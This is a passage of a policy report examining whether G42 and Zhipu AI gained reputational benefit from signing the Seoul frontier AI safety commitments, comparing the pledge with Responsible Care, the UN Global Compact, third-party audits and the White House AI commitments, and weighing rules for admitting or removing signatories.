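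BIS showed only limited trust in G42 with the rule. It let eight American companies in the UAE receive chips and certain military and dual-use goods without a licence, but G42's exemption covers only chips and related computing equipment. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again to keep the exemption.

The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the July decision as repayment for Emirati help, which fits the official account. Warren suspects a less respectable motive. She said Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati royal behind G42, had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm he also heads, used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule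 benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the same rule, BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

Those dealings give people reason to ask whether money influenced the decision, but they do not prove that it did. Whether the administration was rewarding a military ally or doing a favour for a business partner, it would not have needed a safety commitment made to Britain and South Korea.

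### What did G42 tell Washington?

If G42 or its government had thought the pledge impressed American officials, they would probably have mentioned it when making their case. The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* is written largely to persuade Americans that the country is a safe place for their technology. Under headings about trust, the embassy lists a civilian nuclear agreement, Emirati investment in a manufacturer of American defence chips, a US customs post in Abu Dhabi and the agreement between G42 and Microsoft, but not the Seoul commitments.

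The embassy gives more space to a system for tracking chips. G42 is testing a "common operating picture" that should let American officials see who is using the chips in its data centres. G42 says the framework will verify where the hardware is and what customers use it for. The embassy quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who called the plan "a voluntary framework" and "incredibly positive."

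Helberg's praise shows that American officials give G42 credit for voluntary promises that address their worries, which makes the silence about Seoul more significant. The officials wanted to know whether Chinese companies could obtain the chips or use them remotely. The Seoul commitments are about whether an AI model could cause severe harm, and a company could assess its models perfectly while still renting computing power to a customer who worries those officials.

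G42's own account is similar. After the November approval, G42 (2025) credited trust between the two countries and its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules for running American chips. In January 2026 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in Davos that Abu Dhabi and G42 had gone through "a journey of over two years" to show that they were reliable partners. By his account, that effort had begun by January 2024, around the time he announced that G42 was winding down its Chinese partnerships and at least four months before the Seoul commitments.

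By then G42 had more valuable endorsements to advertise. *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (2026), a PR Newswire release from the day after Xiao's remarks, describes a discussion between Xiao and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Because G42 needs American chips, praise from a serving White House official helps it far more than a place on a British list of signatories.

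### Had G42 changed?

Whether the trust G42 gained in Washington was earned depends on which complaint one has in mind.

G42 did change its conduct on China. Its representatives told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, although one admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers stripping out Huawei equipment. The CSIS paper remained sceptical, partly because G42's Chinese investments had passed to another Abu Dhabi firm under the same sheikh. Still, American officials were responding at least partly to a real change in the conduct they had complained about, so this was closer to earned trust than to reputation laundering.

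There is much less evidence of change on surveillance. The most promising evidence is a reported term of the Microsoft deal, which CSIS attributes to the news site Semafor. It forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. If the report is accurate, the contract restricts surveillance more directly than anything in the Seoul commitments. But as described, the term covers only Microsoft's technology, so Presight could still sell surveillance systems built with other companies' products.

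G42's ties to the US government and Microsoft create a risk that resembles reputation laundering. People may hear that both trust G42 and conclude that somebody has investigated the old surveillance allegations and dismissed them, although Washington's public questions were mainly about China. If G42's reputation on surveillance improves for this reason, the Seoul pledge will have contributed little.

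Specialists still remembered the allegations. CSIS researchers visited the UAE in October 2024, five months after Seoul, and the Emirati government paid the travel and accommodation costs of some of the delegation. The National Endowment for Democracy warns about this kind of contact with think tanks. CSIS funded the resulting paper, and the UAE had no part in writing it. The paper still mentioned DarkMatter's hacking and surveillance, repeated the less certain report that G42 had absorbed much of the company, and advised American policymakers to "proceed with caution".

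### What did the first news reports mention?

News reports of the pledge could launder G42's reputation more modestly by introducing it to new readers as a safety-minded company and leaving out its past. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, from which many journalists would have worked, doesn't mention DarkMatter or either firm's ties to its government. The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024), published the same day, introduces G42 as an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company and then turns to Microsoft's investment, without mentioning DarkMatter or Sheikh Tahnoon in that passage.

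In coverage of the Microsoft deal a month earlier, by contrast, the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) said in its first sentence that the UAE's "powerful national security adviser" oversaw G42. The Circuit named the sheikh as chairman directly below its headline.

Both April descriptions of G42 mention its ties to the state, and neither of the May descriptions does. Four texts are far too few to show how the press as a whole treated the company. The National is also based in G42's home city, and the four texts include no British, American or South Korean newspaper reports from 21 and 22 May. A proper test would be to collect all the reports from those two days, count how many mention DarkMatter or the sheikh, and compare them with the same outlets' earlier coverage of G42.

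Limited space could also explain the difference, since a journalist writing about an investment in G42 has to explain who runs it, while one writing about sixteen companies may have only a sentence for each. And an omission does not show that readers came to trust the company. The National cited Microsoft's investment as G42's credential, which again suggests that the investment was doing more for G42's image than the pledge.

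### Zhipu AI had less to launder

Zhipu AI does not clearly meet even the first condition. It signed eight months before it was added to the Entity List, so there was no stigma from the listing for the pledge to remove, and it had no scandal comparable to ToTok. Some foreigners no doubt distrusted Zhipu AI because it was Chinese, and seeing its name beside OpenAI's may have reassured a few of them. That would have raised the company's status without helping it escape the consequences of bad conduct.

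The hosts had wanted a Chinese participant and may have gained more from the association than Zhipu AI did. Rishi Sunak called it "a world first" to have leading companies from so many parts of the globe agree to the same commitments. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, where Zhipu AI began, also praised the agreement's mix of Chinese, American and other firms, rather than Zhipu AI in particular.

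Zhipu AI could have used the pledge to launder its reputation after January 2025, when its reputation had been damaged but the British government still listed it as a signatory. A salesperson could have told a nervous foreign customer that the American government distrusted the company but the British government still counted it among the firms committed to safety. No such conversation has been publicly reported. The pledge plainly failed with the audience that mattered most, the American committee that added Zhipu AI to the Entity List despite its signature.

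Zhipu AI may also have wanted to show investors that it takes safety seriously. It floated successfully in Hong Kong a year after being added to the US Entity List, but it is unclear whether the pledge helped. A reference to Seoul in the company's investor material would show only that its managers or lawyers thought the pledge worth mentioning. Showing that the pledge worked would require an investor who gave it as a reason for buying, and the company's fast-growing revenue is a simpler explanation for the demand.

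The signature may since have become a liability, because it lets critics point to a promised framework that Zhipu AI has not published.

### Opposite fortunes in Washington

G42 and Zhipu AI signed the same document on the same day, and the US government then gave G42 privileged access to chips and restricted Zhipu. The firms differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show that the pledge was worthless, or that it helped only companies from countries friendly to the US.

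China is the United States' main rival in AI, while the UAE is a military partner and a large investor. G42 could win favour by giving up Chinese suppliers and letting Americans monitor its data centres. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company with state investors, had no similar bargain to offer. The Biden administration listed Zhipu AI in its last week, while G42 received its own chip approvals under Donald Trump. Any of these differences could explain why the two firms were treated differently, without the pledge playing a part.

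On the day the Commerce Department approved chips for G42, it approved the same number, on the same conditions, for Humain, a Saudi company that has not signed the Seoul commitments. Of the eight American companies that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security exempted in July 2026, all but Apple and Oracle had signed. Anthropic had also signed but was not exempted, though it may never have asked to be.

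Signing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting chips. It may still have had a small effect. An official already inclined to approve G42's purchase may have found the framework mildly reassuring, and Zhipu AI might have been listed sooner if it had refused to sign. Detecting an effect that small would require internal records or testimony from people involved in the decisions. Freifeld reports that licences for companies like G42 were contentious when officials granted them, so somebody could have brought up the pledge during arguments inside the government. None of the participants has said publicly that anyone did.

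## How have other voluntary codes handled contested members?

The Seoul commitments are only two and a half years old and have twenty signatories, so they offer little evidence of what usually happens when a voluntary code admits companies with damaged reputations. There is more evidence from two older codes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the United Nations Global Compact. Both began much as the Seoul commitments did, with broad promises, self-reporting and almost no penalties, and researchers have compared their members with similar companies that never joined.

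The results give little reason to think that membership alone improves a company. In the best-known study of each code, members did no better than non-members on the problems that were expensive to fix. However, Responsible Care members seem to have had fewer accidents, and the Compact may have improved some privately owned companies.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made signing it a condition of membership.

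The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, just as Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds. A company that had promised ongoing waste reduction could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

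King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two theories about such a programme. The optimistic theory was that peer pressure, shared values and exchanging know-how would improve members even without penalties. Pessimists thought the code would hide poor performance, because outsiders would find it harder to tell a heavy polluter from a careful company if both were members. The polluter would therefore have the most to gain from joining and little reason to change afterwards.

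King and Lenox used data on toxic emissions reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996 by 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty. They then averaged the results for each firm's plants and compared the programme's members (130 in 1990) with the other firms.

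King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to be members if they were dirty, large or well known. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their line of business. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

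More encouragingly, the industry as a whole began improving faster after 1990, mostly because non-members did. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, a code can spread a practice without improving its own members. Another possible cause is that the government had started collecting plants' emissions figures only in 1987, which gave every company a new reason to cut emissions.

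The early programme seems to have reduced accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001, although estimates of the reduction range from less than one to about three per 100 plants a year. It may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion is very expensive for the company that suffers it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. By the same logic, a code for AI companies should work better at getting them to protect their models from theft than at getting them to give up a profitable customer who spies on dissidents.

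Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, whereas the British and South Korean hosts approached at least some of the Seoul signatories. G42 and Zhipu AI therefore did not necessarily join because they had something to hide. But it would be much harder to find out whether they had improved than it was for chemical companies, because no public inventory lists what AI companies sell to police forces or armies.

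### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive sign a letter of commitment. It then reports on its progress every year, but the Compact does not check whether the reports are true.

Georg Kell, then executive director of the UN Global Compact, said in 2010 that the Compact deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve. The same argument would support admitting G42 or Zhipu AI to the Seoul commitments. Critics say the Compact's approach allows "bluewashing", in which a company uses its association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve its image without changing its conduct.

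*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested these claims on 2,950 publicly traded American companies, of which only 42 belonged to the Compact. It used ratings from 2000 to 2010 that counted each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths included recycling programmes and human rights policies, which are fairly cheap to introduce. Concerns included hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour controversies, which cost much more to fix.

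Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns in their ratings than other companies. To separate the effect of joining from these earlier differences, Berliner and Prakash compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years. Members gained about one more strength than non-members, but also about half a concern more. The pattern was the same when they matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits.

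The finding that members did not reduce their concerns is more convincing than the finding that joining made them worse. Forty-two companies is a small number. Some concerns also depend on public controversy, so a member could collect more of them simply because campaigners were watching it. When Berliner and Prakash allowed for unequal scrutiny, the increase in concerns was only weakly significant.

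*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* partly contradicts them. It counts harmful incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 instead of relying on ratings. After joining the Compact, privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents, but listed companies did not. The paper attributes this difference to shareholders' interests conflicting more often with everyone else's at listed companies.

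This result makes it slightly more plausible that signing a code could improve G42 and Zhipu AI, since G42 is privately held and Zhipu AI was until January 2026. But probably few of the private companies in the data had a national security adviser as chairman, as G42 does. Pressure to put the state's interests first could undermine a code as easily as pressure from shareholders could.

### Do outside audits help?

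The chemical industry eventually tried the obvious remedy of outside inspection. In 2002 its trade body, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

Andrew King thought at first that this was working. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, apparently written when the audits were new, he said that the industry had responded constructively to his research with Lenox after some initial resistance, and that their more recent work seemed to show a positive effect. However, he was describing the influence of his own study, and there was not yet much evidence on the audits.

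Early results supported him. A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that emissions from members' plants fell relative to those of other chemical plants after the audits began. Berliner and Prakash cited this research as evidence that monitoring can stop companies from shirking. But the version later published in a journal, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on average.

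*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used records from 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect on accidents.

This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. The annual outside review that G42 promised has a similar weakness.

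Audits may still work under other voluntary codes. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also requires outside audits, and the studies that Berliner and Prakash summarise found mixed results. For example, certified American plants complied better with clean air law, but certification did not improve the regulatory record of British plants.

Audits probably matter more when somebody can act on the results. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was set up by American nuclear companies and has a much better reputation for reducing risk. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Only the home governments of G42 and Zhipu AI, and not the British government, have comparable power over them.

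### The White House commitments

The closest comparison with Seoul is a set of eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House. They include red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

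The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero. Those companies may still have protected their weights, since a company might sensibly keep quiet about its security. But each question on the subject had a public answer from at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

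The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The same was true of the leading developers at Seoul. As a code expands, it tends to take in companies whose practices are further from its commitments. These companies lower the average score, but a code could also do the most good by including them.

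Unlike the studies of the older codes, this study does not compare signatories with companies that did not sign, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. G42's thresholds may have been equally easy to respect if it had no frontier model.

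Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, was a contested signatory of the White House commitments. It scored 37%, the same as Inflection AI, a chatbot developer. None of the eight commitments concerned a company's customers, so the score does not measure the part of Palantir's business that critics object to. The Seoul commitments do not cover G42's customers either.

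Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges use precise wording, suit the kind of company that signs, and let the public check the results, for example through a report after six months. The Seoul commitments are easier for the public to check than the White House commitments because they required a specific document by a specific date, so anyone can see that Zhipu AI missed the deadline.

### Who gets in, and who has to leave?

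The Seoul commitments include no procedure for removing a signatory. Other voluntary codes differ considerably in how they have dealt with members that damage their reputation.

The UN Global Compact turns away very few companies. According to its *Business application handbook*, it bars those under UN sanctions, those the UN lists as ineligible vendors for ethical reasons, and those that earn money from landmines, cluster bombs or making tobacco. Being on a single country's blacklist does not disqualify a company. The Compact can also remove a company that gave false or misleading information when it applied.

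The UN Global Compact is much stricter about annual reporting. Under its *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, it publicly labels a business "non-communicating" if it misses the July deadline for its annual report, and expels it if it still has not reported by 31 December. The Compact first used this power in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire. It expelled another 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. An undated copy of its *Delisted Participants* gives a total of 16,095, including some organisations that are not businesses.

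Removing a company for abuse is far harder. The Compact does so only as a last resort, normally after the company has admitted serious abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. A company accused of serious abuse can therefore remain a member by answering letters and filing even a bland report on time, although the Compact removes harmless companies within months if they forget to report.

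The code for private security companies is better suited to complaints about conduct. Governments, companies and civil society groups drew it up in 2010, three years after guards from the American company Blackwater killed civilians in Baghdad. The three groups jointly run an association in Geneva that certifies member companies, monitors their work, receives complaints about them and can suspend or expel them. A similar body for AI could hear complaints from people who believed that police had used a signatory's product to persecute them, but it would need investigators, money and some access to secret contracts.

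The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, avoids most of these problems by admitting only companies that develop frontier models and can show a strong commitment to making them safe. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies scored highest in the White House study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

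The forum consists of large companies that already had more to report, so this does not show that it made its members safer. Selective membership protects a club's reputation but keeps out the companies that most need to change. A club like this would probably have rejected G42 in 2024 for lacking a frontier model, and G42 might then never have written a safety framework.

### Four rules applied to G42 and Zhipu AI

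The hosts of the Seoul summit could have borrowed from any of these codes. The table shows how four possible rules would have treated the two companies when they signed, when the British government updated the list just before the Paris summit, and now.

| Rule | May 2024 | February 2025 | December 2026 | Who else it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude companies accused of serious abuses | G42 out, Zhipu AI in | G42 out, Zhipu AI probably out | Same as February 2025 | Many large signatories, depending on what counts as abuse |
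| Exclude companies on an official blacklist | Both in | G42 in, Zhipu AI out if the US Entity List counts | Same as February 2025 | Other Chinese AI organisations on the Entity List |
| Admit companies only if they disclose their owners and their security customers | Both could join by disclosing | Both would have more to disclose | Both would still have more to disclose | Any company with secret government contracts |
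| Remove companies that publish no safety framework | Both in, as nothing was due yet | G42 in, Zhipu AI about to miss the deadline | G42 in, Zhipu AI out | Mistral AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI |

A rule against alleged abuses would have kept G42 out from the start, because the reports about ToTok were already public. But somebody would have to decide which allegations to believe, since if an accusation were enough, a single hostile letter from a politician could bar a company. A rule that required an admission or a finding of guilt, as the Compact's does, would apparently not have excluded either firm at any of the three dates, because the American case over Project Raven was against three individuals and a listing on the Entity List is not a court verdict.

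Any conduct rule must also apply to Western signatories with military or surveillance customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the US armed forces, so a rule that disqualified G42 or Zhipu AI for having such customers would disqualify these three companies too.

Official blacklists are easier to apply, but they leave the decision to whichever government wrote the list. Using the US Entity List would have removed Zhipu AI based on evidence the hosts may never have seen. It would also bar the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to a network whose founding document calls for early warning thresholds. It would have allowed G42 to remain, because the United States did not list it.

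Neither G42 nor Zhipu is under UN sanctions, so the Compact's reliance on those sanctions would have made no difference to either company, though it looks fairer. China and the United States can each veto Security Council sanctions, so the UN is unlikely to list a company that either government wants to protect.

A disclosure requirement would have placed more demands on both firms without excluding them. In May 2024, G42 would have had to say who controlled it, which police and security agencies bought from its subsidiary Presight, and whether it would sell them frontier models. Much of this was already known, but critics could have held G42 to its own statement. Zhipu AI would have had to say whether it had military customers.

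Neither company has since voluntarily disclosed enough information to satisfy such a rule. G42's transparency report does not mention Presight, and Zhipu AI's investor documents describe only its largest customers. A company could also lie or leave things out, and some contracts are secret by law. The hosts could have partly addressed these problems by accepting general descriptions, such as "police forces in three countries", and by adopting the Compact's power to remove a company that gave false information.

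Removal for not publishing is the easiest of the four rules to enforce, because nobody has to assess secret intelligence or decide what counts as abuse. If the hosts had adopted this rule and allowed five months' grace after the Paris summit, as the Compact does after its July deadline, Zhipu AI, Mistral (the only French signatory) and several others would have lost their places in July 2025 unless they had published by then. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later and would have needed a later deadline.

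If none of the companies had responded to the threat, twelve signatories would have remained, with none from China or the European Union. That would be a serious loss for a pledge meant to be global. Berliner and Prakash warn that strict rules can leave a programme with too few members. But removal need not be permanent. The Compact lets companies apply to rejoin if they submit an up-to-date report, explain why they lost their place and say what they have corrected. For Zhipu AI, the equivalent would be to publish the framework it promised at Seoul.

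This rule would also have given G42 better publicity than it has now. It would be one of only twelve companies to have kept their places, even though nobody would have asked about its sales to police. The hosts could have reduced that problem by also requiring disclosure on entry. Together, the two rules would have put pressure on each firm where its record was weakest, without requiring the hosts to decide whether every allegation was true.
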